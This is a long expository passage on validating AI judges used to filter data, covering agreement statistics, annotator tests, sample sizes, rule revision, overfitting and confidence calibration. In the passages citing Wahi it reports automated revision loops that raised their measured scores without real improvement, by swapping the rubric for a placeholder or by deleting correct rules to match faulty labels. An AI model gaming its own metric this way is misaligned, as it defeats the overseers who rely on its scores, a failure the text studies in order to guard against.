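A team can raise almost any agreement statistic by dropping the items on which raters disagree. Steigerwald and Albrecht asked five counselling professionals and four AI models to rate 253 machine-written subject lines for counselling emails as good, fair or poor. Agreement among the nine raters, measured by alpha, was below 0.667, a common minimum for drawing conclusions. When they kept only the 137 subject lines (54.2 percent) on which at least six of the nine raters agreed, alpha rose to 0.70.

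The higher alpha doesn't mean that the raters became more reliable. Three people who label items good or bad by flipping coins will agree unanimously on about a quarter of them, and alpha computed on only those items is 1. Steigerwald and Albrecht report the selection openly, but the 0.70 applies only to the subject lines they kept. The selection also changed the mix of ratings, removing 57 percent of the "fair" ratings and 37 percent of the "poor" ones.

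The same selection can overstate a judge's accuracy. *Jawboning the Fed* points out that keeping only articles on which at least two human raters agree selects easier cases and "mechanically" inflates the model's accuracy. The full corpus will also contain the kinds of items that raters dispute, and the filter has to accept, reject or defer them. A held-out set should therefore keep its disputed items. The team can settle each one by discussion, or report results separately for unanimous and disputed items.

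### The alternative annotator test

In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) replace the informal comparison with a statistical test of whether the model represents a group of annotators about as well as one of its members does. The test needs at least three annotators and between 50 and 100 items. For categorical labels, it works as follows.

1. Remove one annotator, *j*. For each item, calculate the share of the remaining annotators who gave the same label as the model, and the share who gave the same label as *j*.
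2. Let ρᶠ be the proportion of items on which the model's share is at least as high as *j*'s, and ρʰ the proportion on which *j*'s is at least as high as the model's. Ties count towards both.
3. Test whether ρᶠ is significantly greater than ρʰ − ε. The margin ε allows for the higher cost of human labels.
4. Repeat this for every annotator, and correct the results for the number of tests.
5. The model passes if it wins against at least half of the annotators.

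Suppose two beekeepers mark an answer "keep", a third marks it "reject", and the judge says "keep". If the third beekeeper is removed, the judge matches both of the others and the third matches neither, so the judge does better on this item. If either of the other two is removed instead, the judge and that beekeeper each match one of the remaining two, so they tie.

The margin, ε, makes the test more lenient than its name suggests. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* sets it at 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts. Suppose an expert does better than the judge on 25 percent of items, the judge does better on 10 percent, and they tie on the rest. The 15-point gap is within the 0.2 margin, so with enough items the judge wins against that expert. Accepting a somewhat worse judge may make sense for someone who pays for labels, but the test allows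 the largest margin for experts, whose standard a filter is supposed to reproduce.

Calderon and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, on ten datasets. On nine of them, at least one model passed with at least one prompt.

The test requires the same people to label every item, which is often impractical. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement. It repeatedly draws a random sample of items and three human labels for each, replaces one of the three with the model's label, and compares alpha before and after. The model passes if the data show, at the 5 percent significance level, that the replacement doesn't increase disagreement (1 − α) by more than a tenth. For example, if the humans' alpha is 0.60, the replacement may lower it to 0.56 but no further.

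Omar and colleagues tried the new test on simulated data, where they knew whether the model was more accurate than the humans. The test passed 88 percent of the more accurate models with 100 items and 98 percent with 200. It passed fewer than 5 percent of the less accurate ones. These rates hardly changed when annotators had few items in common, even when each simulated person labelled only one item, but every item still needs at least three human labels. He and colleagues used two experts for OpsLLM, which is too few for either test.

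On real data, 18 models were tested on 20 datasets in 201 combinations, of which 71 (35 percent) passed with the default prompt. When each model used its best prompt for each dataset, 95 (47 percent) passed. That figure is somewhat optimistic, because the prompts were compared on the same items as the test. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of the 20 datasets with at least one prompt. Results depended heavily on the task. All the models passed on a set of restaurant reviews, and none passed on a dataset about loneliness, where the humans' alpha was 0.90 and the best model would have reduced it to 0.61.

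On one image dataset that has independent correct answers, nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as the average annotator, and eight of them passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations did. Of all 71 combinations that passed under the default prompt, 49 increased alpha, which supports the earlier point that agreement among humans is not an upper limit.

A pass means less when the human annotators hardly agree. In the simulations, a model that answered at random began to pass once the humans' alpha fell below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues recommend the test only when alpha is at least 0.2. Even a valid pass shows only that the judge can stand in for a typical annotator. Neither test measures purity, and a team that wants 95 percent purity from a mostly bad collection may need a judge far more accurate than one annotator.

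### How many labelled items are enough?

Every figure from a labelled sample has a margin of error. For an observed share *p* among *n* items, Wilson's 95 percent interval is

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96.

If a judge agrees with the experts on 95 percent of 1,000 items, the 95 percent confidence interval for its agreement rate runs from about 93.5 to 96.2 percent. With 100 items, it runs from 89 to 98 percent. Chrome for Developers suggests a final test on 15 to 20 new items. A judge that gets 19 of 20 right has an interval from 76 to 99 percent, so a test of that size can reveal a serious failure but can't confirm that a filter is good.

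These intervals account only for sampling error and don't correct for tuning on the same items. If a model scores 95 percent on the seed set used to tune it, as He and colleagues required, its true agreement may well be below 93.5 percent. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* counts any prompt change made after looking at disagreements, even informally, as tuning.

The relevant *n* is often much smaller than the sample. The judge in the first table rejected 50 of 100 bad items, so the interval for its rejection rate is 40 to 60 percent, even though the experts labelled 1,000 items. A random sample of 200 from the same collection would contain about 20 bad items. If the judge rejected 10 of them, the interval would be 30 to 70 percent.

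Purity takes less labeling to measure, because the experts need to label only items that the filter accepted. If they approve 285 of 300 randomly chosen acceptances, purity is 95 percent, with an interval from 92 to 97 percent. Purity doesn't measure how many good items the filter rejected, so the experts also have to label a sample of the rejections to estimate that.

Comparing a judge with expert agreement requires enough items that more than one expert has labelled. In *Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2026), two authors labelled 100 outputs between them, with only 22 labelled by both. They agreed on 20 of those, or 91 percent, with an interval from about 72 to 97 percent. This interval is too wide to show whether the judge, which also matched the human labels 91 percent of the time, was better or worse than a second person.

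*Auto-Features* had a similar imbalance. The model labelled all 1,301 records, but only 108 had labels from two people. Kappa was 0.64 between humans (interval 0.55 to 0.73) and 0.68 between humans and the model (interval 0.65 to 0.71). Labelling more records with the model would not have narrowed the human interval, because that would require a second human label on more of the records.

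## How are the filtering rules revised, and when does revision stop helping?

Agreement statistics show how often a judge and the experts disagree, but to improve the filter, a team also has to find out why. Most teams run the judge on the seed set, collect its disagreements with the experts, look for the cause of each one, edit the rules, and repeat.

OpenAI's *Using GPT‑4 for content moderation* (2023) is an early public description of this loop. A moderation policy tells an online platform which posts to remove, so it works much like a filter's rule set. Policy experts label a small "golden set" of examples. GPT-4 then reads the policy and labels the same examples without seeing the experts' answers. Where the labels differ, the experts ask GPT-4 for its reasoning, look for ambiguity in the policy and clarify the wording. They repeat the labelling and clarification until they are satisfied.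 According to OpenAI, this shortened policy development from months to hours. The steps do not include a final test on new examples.

### Finding the cause of a disagreement

An ambiguous rule is only one possible cause of a disagreement between the judge and the experts. Suppose the beekeepers reject an answer that recommends a banned treatment, and their judge accepts it. If the rules prohibit banned treatments without listing them, the rules need a list. If the rules already include the list but the judge didn't apply it, more wording may not help, and the team could try a different output format or a stronger model. If the beekeeper misread the answer, the label should be corrected and the rules left as they are.

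Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues (2026), in *MA-Bench*, found a fault in the wording of a rubric that a judge used to grade military planning briefs. Most of the pass-or-fail items described something a brief should contain, but some described a mistake, so a "pass" on those meant that the brief had made the mistake. On the most serious mistakes, the judge agreed with the majority of four experts on only 64 percent of verdicts, compared with 78 percent overall. From the graders' notes, the team traced the problem to the reversed meaning of "pass" and corrected 13 items worded the other way round.

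A judge's explanation can reveal this kind of confusion when the verdict alone would look like poor judgment. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, one criterion failed any response that asked the user follow-up questions. Haiku 4.5 correctly explained that a response had asked such questions and should fail, then recorded the criterion as met.

Faulty labels can do more damage, because an automatic loop will change good rules to match them. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a loop that rewrote the instructions of an AI agent reviewing contracts. A bug in converting reviewers' feedback to labels had marked some violations as compliant, including an agreement without mandatory tax clauses. The agent correctly flagged the missing clauses, but the loop counted this as an error and deleted the tax rules from the agent's instructions. This improved the measured score but made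 the agent worse at reviewing contracts.

Sometimes an item lacks the information needed to judge it, and rewording the rules cannot supply that information. *AutoRefine* (Shahidi, Poon and colleagues, 2026) tunes judges of AI-written code changes at Meta. In the study, two teams of engineers reviewed 25 changes that had failed hidden tests, along with other changes. They saw the title, summary and code, but not the tests. One team identified only 2 of the 25 as incorrect, and the other only 3. A judge given the same material would need better inputs.

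### Criteria that change during grading

Experts often don't fully know their own criteria until they have graded some items. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine industry practitioners use EvalGen, a tool that proposes criteria for a model's outputs and selects automatic checks that match the user's grades. The outputs were lists of well-known people and things that GPT-3.5 Turbo had extracted from tweets. Five of the nine wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted existing ones. The researchers call this "criteria drift".

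Two participants, for example, at first rejected any output in which even one extracted name was not a proper noun. After seeing more outputs, they wanted to require only that most of the names be proper nouns. One of them twice gave an output a bad grade just to stay consistent with earlier grades. Doing so makes the labels more uniform, but it trains the judge on a standard the grader no longer holds.

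The sessions were short and the participants were software practitioners, so experts with long-established standards may change their minds less. But Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would have settled the criteria, because participants were adapting them to the outputs they saw. The two participants who graded some outputs before choosing criteria found this useful. A third regretted not doing so and suggested that everyone look at 20 examples first. The equivalent for a filter is to read a varied sample of the raw data before writing the first rules.

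Changing the criteria can make earlier labels obsolete. Suppose the beekeepers have labelled half of their 300 seed pairs when they decide that an answer needn't mention climate if the question already names a region. If the new rule would change 18 of those early labels, 6 percent of the 300 seed labels are out of date. A judge that applied the new rule perfectly would agree with the labels on only 94 percent of the pairs, so it couldn't meet the 95 percent target that He and colleagues set. Any edit that raised the agreement would probably make the judge follow the old rule more closely.

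The remedy is to relabel the affected items. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?* (Kochelka, Papáček et al., 2026), four annotators scored how faithfully generated sentences matched the facts supplied to a model. They discussed each unclear example, added the decision to their guidelines, and at the end reviewed all their scores using the completed guidelines. This requires reading the seed set a second time, though a team that records which rule decided each label can review only the labels a change affects. The experts should relabel without seeing the judge's verdicts, or they may come to agree with it.

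Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues revised some rubric items after their experts had graded them. As a check that took less work, they recalculated agreement on only the 137 items that the final revision left unchanged. Kappa was 0.51, close to the 0.54 for the whole sample, so the revised items had little effect on the result.

### Automated revision

A language model can also write the edits. *AutoRefine* uses labels such as test results, but expert labels would work the same way. Each round of revision has four steps.

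1. The judge labels the training items under its current prompt, and the program calculates Scott's pi, the chance-corrected agreement between the judge's verdicts and the labels.
2. For each disagreement, a language model compares the judge's verdict and reasoning with the label and proposes edits.
3. The edits must be balanced, so each new reason to reject comes with a reason to accept.
4. A second call to the model applies the edits, within a limit on the prompt's length.

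The loop stops when pi reaches a target, when no disagreements remain, or after a maximum number of rounds, which was five in these experiments. The final prompt is the version that performs best on a separate validation set.

Pi is a better objective here than the agreement rate. About 85 percent of the test items were good, so a judge that accepted everything would have had an agreement rate of about 85 percent but a pi of −0.08. Pairing the edits pushes the judge to be both stricter and more lenient, whereas the routine of He and colleagues tends to make the rules ever stricter.

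Shahidi and colleagues tested the method on an AI agent's solutions to coding tasks, which software tests had marked as passing or failing. They used 127 solutions for training, 85 for validation and 85 for testing. The judge could compare each solution with the engineers' own, but it couldn't see the software tests. It scored each solution on five weighted checks and accepted those above a threshold. The results below are averages over three runs on the test set.

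| Judge | Scott's pi | Bad solutions rejected | Good solutions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 0.36 | 50% | 89% |
| Original prompt, threshold tuned on the training set | 0.33 | 69% | 80% |
| Revised prompt | 0.60 | 64% | 95% |

Calculated from these rates, purity rose from about 91 percent with the original prompt to about 94 percent with the revised one. Tuning the threshold alone would have given nearly the same purity but discarded a fifth of the good solutions, whereas the revised prompt discarded a twentieth. Revision was therefore most useful for keeping good solutions. The test set had only 13 bad solutions, so the true rejection rate, measured at 64 percent, could plausibly be anywhere from about 36 to 82 percent. The gain in pi over the judge with the tuned threshold is better supported, because its 95 percent interval stayed above zero in all three runs.

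A second judge, which gave a verdict without scoring separate checks, improved less, with pi rising from 0.46 to 0.54. The share of bad solutions it rejected rose from 38 to 73 percent, but the share of its rejections that were correct fell from 80 to 53 percent.

Examining the judge's mistakes seems to help more than generating many rewrites. *SPLICE* (2026) tuned a rubric to match human ratings of chatbot answers, with six models as judges and 400 validation examples. Repeated criticism and selection worked better than sampling up to 15 rewrites and choosing the best. The sampled rewrites did worse than the hand-written rubric.

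Automated revision also needs protection against wrong labels. Shahidi and colleagues use a second model, the "teacher", which reads the label along with the judge's input. It explains the label if it can, and otherwise it usually drops the item from the training set. To test this, they flipped a quarter of the labels at random in a set of 185 code changes. The teacher reduced the share of wrong labels from 24.9 to 20.4 percent, but it kept 19 of the 22 bad changes that now had a "good" label. Such errors harm purity most, because a judge tuned to match them learns to accept bad items. The teacher's prompt was deliberately written to favour keeping good changes, and a team building a strict filter would have to alter it.

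### When rewriting stops helping

Wahi reports six rounds of revising a judge that rated the code in 54 software directories from 1 to 5. The table gives how many ratings exactly matched the reference label (calculated from the published percentages) and the mean absolute error, which is the average distance in points between the rating and the reference label.

| Round | Change to the prompt | Exact matches | Mean error |
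|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original rubric | 25 of 54 | 0.67 |
| 2 | Tighter definitions to reduce leniency | 24 | 0.69 |
| 3 | Maximum score for code with memory leaks in server software | 25 | 0.69 |
| 4 | Instructions to verify the code step by step | 24 | 0.65 |
| 5 | Maximum score for a similar leak in user interfaces | 23 | 0.72 |
| 6 | Reasons before the score | 28 | 0.57 |

Four rounds of new rules produced no progress. The sixth round kept the rubric's wording but required the judge to write its reasons before its score. A language model generates text in order, so reasons written after the score cannot affect it. Wahi argues that a model may ignore a rule or apply it only partly, but must follow a fixed output order.

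The evidence for this is thin. The sixth version matched five more labels than the fifth but only three more than the original, and each version ran once. The reference labels are also weak, because senior engineers scored only 15 of the 54 directories. A model tuned to those scores labelled the other 39, so most of the table measures agreement with another model. *Agreement Without Alignment* also tested the official grading prompt for the medical benchmark HealthBench, which asks for an explanation before the verdict. That prompt agreed with physicians less than any other prompt in the experiment, though it also differed from the other prompts in other ways. Changing the output order takes little effort, but a team should test it on labelled items like any other edit.

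Other disagreements remain because the experts disagree with one another. In *MA-Bench*, the four experts split evenly on 26 of 190 verdicts, so no rule edit could make the judge agree with the majority on those verdicts. When most of the remaining disagreements are like this, the experts have to agree on a standard before further editing can help.

An automated loop may also keep raising its score without improving the judge. In an early prototype that Wahi describes, the editing model replaced the whole rubric with a placeholder. The judge then returned ordinary prose that the scoring program couldn't read, and the program silently entered a 3 for every rating. The human ratings were closer on average to 3 than to the original judge's scattered 4s and 5s, so the mean error fell from 0.96 to 0.92. The loop selected the placeholder as the best rubric, and only a human audit caught the mistake.

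A chance-corrected measure would have exposed this failure, because a judge that gives every item the same rating cannot score above zero on kappa or pi. The program should also have counted unreadable answers as errors.

An edit that seems sensible can cause errors elsewhere. Over about 50 rounds of revision in Wahi's systems, automatic checks blocked or reversed 13 changes. A reviewing model had approved six of them, but they lowered the pass rate when the program ran them, in one case from 88.9 to 33.3 percent. Because reading an edit doesn't reliably show its effect, the judge should label the whole seed set again after each edit, including the items it previously got right.

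### Revising without expert labels

Since expert labels are expensive, a team might hope to find and fix unclear rules by comparing several model judges. *Agreement Without Alignment* tested this idea with Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. It used three datasets, SummEval (news summaries), HealthBench (medical conversations) and USR Topical-Chat (conversational replies), and used human labels only to evaluate the results.

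The experiment divided the rubrics into 75 clauses and, on a fifth of the data, measured how often each pair of judges gave different verdicts on each clause. It then selected the most disputed clauses, up to five for each quality being rated and never more than half of them. Opus 5.5 rewrote each of these once, after reading the items that had divided the judges and the reasons they gave. Where possible, the new version included examples that all five judges had passed or failed.

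Almost any edit that adds examples might raise agreement, so the experiment included a control. The same editor rewrote 23 clauses chosen at random from those the procedure had not selected, the same number as it had selected. The next table gives the changes in agreement on the remaining data, with 95 percent intervals.

| Dataset | Alpha among judges, compared with the original rubric | Alpha among judges, compared with the random-clause control | Agreement with humans, compared with the original rubric |
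|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval | +0.069 (0.046 to 0.092) | +0.074 (0.047 to 0.097) | −0.007 (−0.037 to 0.021) |
| HealthBench | −0.012 (−0.031 to 0.007) | +0.003 (−0.017 to 0.023) | −0.023 (−0.043 to −0.003) |
| USR | +0.027 (0.007 to 0.047) | +0.007 (−0.009 to 0.023) | +0.005 (−0.011 to 0.023) |

The last column uses a different measure for each dataset, so the sizes of its values can't be compared between rows. On SummEval, editing the disputed clauses made the judges agree more with one another, while editing random clauses had little effect. Disagreement among the judges therefore did identify clauses that they read differently. But the experiment detected no increase in the judges' agreement with the experts.

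On USR, agreement among judges rose by less than the 0.05 that the experiment required. Neither this gain nor the fall in human agreement on HealthBench was significant after correction for nine tests. The method could have little effect on HealthBench because the edited clauses applied to only 15 percent of its test items.

On all three datasets, agreement with humans was lower after editing the disputed clauses than after editing random ones, by 0.022, 0.007 and 0.012. All three intervals include zero, so the differences may be due to chance. The editor came from the same family as three of the judges and rewrote each clause only once. Repeated edits or another editor might do better.

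Still, the likely reason for the failure would apply to any method without human labels. If a rule has two reasonable readings, disagreement among judges can reveal that it is ambiguous, but not which reading the experts intended. The editor may choose the wrong one and make all the judges apply it consistently. *Agreement Without Alignment* therefore recommends using disagreement to find unclear clauses, and a small set of human labels or the original instructions to decide what they should mean. A team could then focus its experts' time on the items whose verdict depends on how a disputed rule is read.

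### Rules that fit only the seed set

Expert labels can also mislead a team that uses them too often. Suppose it writes ten versions of a prompt, each of which would agree with the experts on a share *a* of all items. On a seed set of *n* items, the versions will score differently by luck. If their scores vary independently, the best of the ten will on average score about

*a* + 1.54 √(*a*(1 − *a*)/*n*).

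With *a* = 0.8, the winner will appear to reach about 86 percent on 100 items, or just under 84 percent on 300, even though no version is better than the others. Real versions of a prompt share many of their mistakes, which reduces this effect. But the formula covers only the choice among finished versions, and edits written in response to particular seed items add further bias.

Kochelka and colleagues tested how well a tuned prompt worked on new items. They refined the prompt on 540 labelled sentences with DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview as the judge, then labelled another 108 sentences after finalising it. DeepSeek's weighted kappa, which penalises large differences in score more than small ones, fell from 0.555 on the tuning set to 0.350 on the new sentences. They attribute the drop to overfitting. With the same prompt, the kappas of four other judge configurations changed by no more than 0.05,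 so the new sentences were probably not harder in general.

Kimi K3, one of the four, scored 0.712 on the tuning set and 0.711 on the new sentences, using a prompt tuned for a different model. Changing the judge solved a problem that editing the prompt had not, so a team whose revisions have stalled should try its current rules on other models before writing more rules.

Wahi reports a larger drop. A judge tuned on 15 directories matched 80 percent of the labels for those directories, but with the same prompt it matched only 51.9 percent of the labels for all 54. Overfitting may not explain the whole drop, because the tuning labels came from engineers and most of the others came from a model.

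Some overfitted rules can be recognised before any test. Wahi suggests asking whether a rule would still be correct if every case in the evaluation set were replaced. A limit on contract length would pass if it came from a professional standard, but an identically worded limit would fail if the editor had inferred it from three bad contracts that happened to exceed it. Wahi's reviewing model also rejects edits that copy about ten or more consecutive words from a training case, and a program limits the number of edits in each round.

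These checks can't replace the final test on held-out items, which has to be large enough to be informative. In Wahi's largest test, the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on 81 training cases and by 10.5 points on 19 held-out cases, which suggests the changes carried over to new cases. Most of the other held-out sets had only four to eight cases, so a single case could move the result by 12 to 25 points.

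The test items must also resemble the data that the filter will process. Shahidi and colleagues retuned a judge after the AI agent whose code it assessed had changed. On 17 recent code changes, pi rose from 0.16 to 0.51, but on 16 older ones it fell from 0.50 to −0.02. The samples are tiny, and the interval for the gain on recent changes starts at zero. If a corpus comes from several sources and most edits to the rules respond to mistakes in one of them, agreement could similarly fall on the others. Reporting the final test results separately for each source would reveal this.

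If the final result is disappointing, the team will want to study the errors and revise the rules again. Doing so makes those test items part of the seed set, so the experts have to label new ones before anyone can measure the revised filter fairly.

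## Does a judge's confidence show when it is right?

Some of the judge's verdicts will still be wrong, however well a team revises its rules. A confidence gate can catch them only if the judge tends to be less confident when it is wrong. Most confidence scores help distinguish right verdicts from wrong ones, but how much they help depends on the model, the task and the source of the score.

### Sources of confidence

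The simplest way to get a judge's confidence is to ask for it in the prompt, either as a level, such as the High or Medium in OpsLLM's filter, or as a number from 0 to 100. This works with any model and needs no extra calls.

A language model also computes a probability for each token (a word or part of a word) that it could write next, so the probability of the label can serve as confidence. Tian, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, give the formula for a judge that chooses between A and B. If the model's raw scores for the two labels are *s* and *t*, then

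*p*(A) = exp(*s*) / [exp(*s*) + exp(*t*)],

and the confidence is the larger of *p*(A) and *p*(B). Many providers no longer offer these probabilities. According to Hsiao (2026), in *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Anthropic's Claude models have never returned them, Google's Gemini models stopped with version 3.0 Pro, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 return them only in some configurations.

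To measure self-consistency, the team runs the same prompt several times with some randomness and uses the share of runs that gave the most common verdict as the confidence. If nine out of ten runs return "keep", the confidence is 0.9.

Simulated annotators, a method from Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, vary the examples in the prompt instead. Each of *N* prompts contains a few items labelled by one human annotator, so that the model imitates that person's preferences. The confidence in a verdict on item *x* is

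*c*(*x*) = max over *y* of (1/*N*) Σⱼ *pⱼ*(*y* | *x*),

where *pⱼ*(*y* | *x*) is the probability of label *y* after the examples from annotator *j*. When the simulated annotators disagree, the average falls towards 0.5. Jung and colleagues used five annotators with five examples each.

The judge's written reasoning offers another signal. VERDI, a method that Qi, Dantsev and Sun (2026) developed at the job site Indeed, has the judge check each claim in a text separately before it gives a verdict. A program then measures what share of the reasoning steps support the verdict, how one-sided the claims are, how many of the quoted passages occur in the source, and how often features such as hedging words appear. A small statistical model, fitted to labelled examples, combines these measures into one score.

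A probe uses a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, to estimate whether its verdict is right. In *Calibrating LLM Judges*, Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025) recorded a judge's activations at the last token of its output and trained a linear model to predict from them the probability that the verdict was right. They trained it to minimise the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). This method requires access to the judge's internals, which most commercial models don't provide, and labelled verdicts to train on. Radharapu and colleagues drew theirs from a dataset of about 23,000 comparisons, far more than a typical seed set contains.

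### Calibration error and AUROC

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far a judge's stated confidence is from its actual accuracy. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well confidence separates right verdicts from wrong ones. To calculate both for the beekeepers' judge, suppose its stated confidence is 95 percent for its high-confidence verdicts and 70 percent for the others.

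| Stated confidence | Right | Wrong | Total | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 100 | 20 | 120 | 83% |
| 70% | 44 | 36 | 80 | 55% |

For ECE, verdicts with similar confidence go into the same bin. The gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin *b* counts in proportion to the number of verdicts *n_b* in it:

ECE = Σ (*n_b*/*n*) |accuracy − confidence|.

The gaps here are about 12 and 15 points, so ECE is 0.6 × 0.117 + 0.4 × 0.15, or 0.13.

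AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is chance level, and 1 means perfect separation. The 144 right and 56 wrong verdicts form 8,064 pairs. The right verdict has the higher confidence in 3,600 of them, and 3,584 are ties, so AUROC is (3,600 + 1,792) / 8,064, or 0.67.

If the judge stated 83 and 55 percent instead, its ECE would drop almost to zero, but its AUROC would still be 0.67. AUROC is the more useful measure for a gate, which relies on how the scores rank verdicts.

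Even AUROC can mislead for a filter if it pools all verdicts, because purity depends only on the pairs the judge accepts. The judge accepted 80 pairs with high confidence, 72 of them correctly, and 48 with low confidence, 24 of them correctly. AUROC is 0.75 among these acceptances but only 0.54 among the rejections. This judge's confidence can therefore help a team raise purity, but it is almost no help in finding good pairs that the judge rejected. The published AUROC figures below pool all verdicts, so a team should calculate AUROC separately for its own judge's acceptances.

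### The comparison from 2024

Jung and colleagues compared several confidence measures on AlpacaEval, a set of paired chatbot answers with human preferences. The judge in the table is GPT-4-turbo.

| Confidence measure | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Stated number | 0.215 | 0.550 |
| Token probability | 0.217 | 0.642 |
| Examples with random labels | 0.113 | 0.705 |
| Simulated annotators | 0.095 | 0.723 |

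GPT-4-turbo's stated confidence was barely better than chance at separating verdicts that matched the human majority from those that didn't. Simulated annotators did much better, but most of their gain over token probability on this dataset seems to come from averaging over prompts with different examples rather than from imitating people. The control in the third row, which used examples with random labels, achieved about four fifths of that gain in AUROC. On TL;DR, a dataset of summaries, however, random labels left AUROC almost unchanged (0.734, against 0.731 for token probability), while real labels raised it to 0.755.

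A variant that used the annotators' majority labels reached 0.718 on AlpacaEval. This result is relevant to teams like OpsLLM's, whose experts resolve their disagreements and keep one label per item.

### Overconfidence in newer judges

Tian and colleagues tested 14 models on JudgeBench, where the judge has to pick the correct answer from two. The expected calibration error (ECE) of the models' stated confidence ranged from 0.12 to 0.74. Other measures of confidence were not reliably better calibrated. GPT-4o's ECE was 0.39 for stated confidence, 0.45 for token probabilities and 0.47 for agreement across ten runs.

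A judge's stated confidence also seems to hardly reflect its ability. If a judge is overconfident in every bin, its ECE equals its average confidence minus its accuracy. On that assumption, ten of the 14 judges had an average confidence between 88 and 95 percent, although their accuracy ranged from 20 to 77 percent. The lowest accuracies are worse than guessing, probably because JudgeBench normally shows each pair in both orders and counts inconsistent choices as errors. That scoring makes weak judges look more overconfident than they would on single verdicts.

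Better prompts can reduce the problem. Hsiao had ten judges check texts against their sources, told them that they had been consistently overconfident in the past, and asked them to argue for both verdicts before choosing one. ECE fell for all ten judges, for example from 9.1 to 3.3 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 12.7 to 9.1 percent for GPT-5.4. Nearly all of this improvement came from the warning about overconfidence. With both additions, balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on true and on false items) fell by an average of 1.8 points for older models and rose by 0.7 points for newer ones.

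Hsiao also compared stated confidence with a score based on token probabilities, using expert ratings of summaries. On the more subjective qualities, the token-based score held up better in older GPT models, but stated confidence held up better in GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The older advice to prefer token probabilities may therefore no longer apply, even where a provider still offers them. A warning that merely lowered every score would improve ECE without helping a gate. Hsiao found that the scores also spread over more of the scale, which gives a team more thresholds to choose from, but the study did not measure AUROC.

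A team that changes its judge has to measure the new judge's calibration, because a newer or more accurate model isn't necessarily better calibrated. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) asked 15 models to answer 200 questions and state their confidence. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and newer models were not always better calibrated than older ones.

### Token probabilities and reasoning traces

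Qi and colleagues found that token probabilities can be nearly constant. Their judges returned structured output, a fixed format that a program can read. With GPT-4.1-mini, over 99 percent of the label probabilities were above 0.999, whether the verdict was right or wrong. This is unsurprising when a judge writes its reasons before its label, the order Wahi recommended for accuracy. Once the judge has written that a claim is unsupported, it is almost certain to answer "no", even if its analysis is mistaken.

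Token probabilities from the three Qwen3.5 models were worse than chance at separating correct verdicts from errors, with an AUROC between 0.32 and 0.49 on two public datasets. In four of the six combinations of model and dataset, the average probability was higher on errors than on correct verdicts. A filter that kept the verdicts with the highest probabilities would have favoured errors. VERDI's AUROC in the same six combinations was between 0.56 and 0.70. With GPT-4.1-mini, it reached 0.72 on news summaries, 0.74 on general claims and 0.91 on scientific claims.

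However, no source of confidence was best in every test. The job site Indeed uses judges to check machine-written text about job applicants. Qi and colleagues compared the AUROC of three sources of confidence on four of Indeed's criteria, again with GPT-4.1-mini.

| Criterion | Token probability | Stated confidence | VERDI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are the claims about the applicant accurate? | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.83 |
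| Are the skills mentioned relevant? | 0.84 | 0.61 | 0.88 |
| Does the text make any claims about the applicant? | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Does the text overpromise? | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.46 |

VERDI did best where the judge had to compare claims with a source or weigh their relevance. It did worse than chance on overpromising, which is a question of tone with little evidence to quote.

One of its signals, the share of reasoning steps that support the verdict, can also be low for a correct rejection when a single failure is enough to reject an item. Suppose an answer meets two of the beekeepers' three rules but recommends a banned treatment. The rejection is clearly correct, yet only one of the three steps supports it. An acceptance requires all three steps to be favourable, so an unfavourable step is a real warning that the acceptance may be wrong. The signal should therefore be more useful for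 checking acceptances, and purity depends on those.

A judge's reasoning can also be consistent but wrong. In 59 percent of the judge's errors on FEVER, a dataset of claims to check against Wikipedia, at least 80 percent of the reasoning steps supported the wrong verdict. Qi and colleagues attribute these errors to misread evidence and borderline claims, and conclude that no signal extracted from the finished reasoning could detect them.

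### Linear probes

A judge's internal activations might reveal uncertainty that its text doesn't. On JudgeBench, which the probes had not seen in training, a probe on Llama 70B had an expected calibration error (lower is better) of 0.077. The error was 0.145 for stated confidence and 0.243 for self-consistency over ten runs, which took about ten times as much compute.

On RewardBench, an easier benchmark, the order was often reversed, with stated confidence better calibrated than the probe. For Qwen 32B, stated confidence had an ECE of 0.027 and the probe 0.106. Radharapu and colleagues explain that the judges were right so often on these items that their usual overconfidence was nearly justified, while the probe's estimates remained cautious. Caution suits a filter where purity matters more than recall. But Radharapu and colleagues trained and tested the probes for calibration, which they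 note doesn't imply a good ranking of right and wrong verdicts. Anyone using a probe as a gate should measure its AUROC first.

### Repeatable but wrong verdicts

Self-consistency measures only how repeatable a judge's answers are, though it may seem more objective than a confidence score the judge makes up. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) shows how far repeatability can be from correctness. The study used tau2-bench, a benchmark in which an AI agent serves simulated customers of an airline or a shop and can change records in a database. A written policy determines which changes the agent may make. Two agents, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, each attempted 90 tasks three times under each of four sets of safeguards, for a total of 2,160 episodes.

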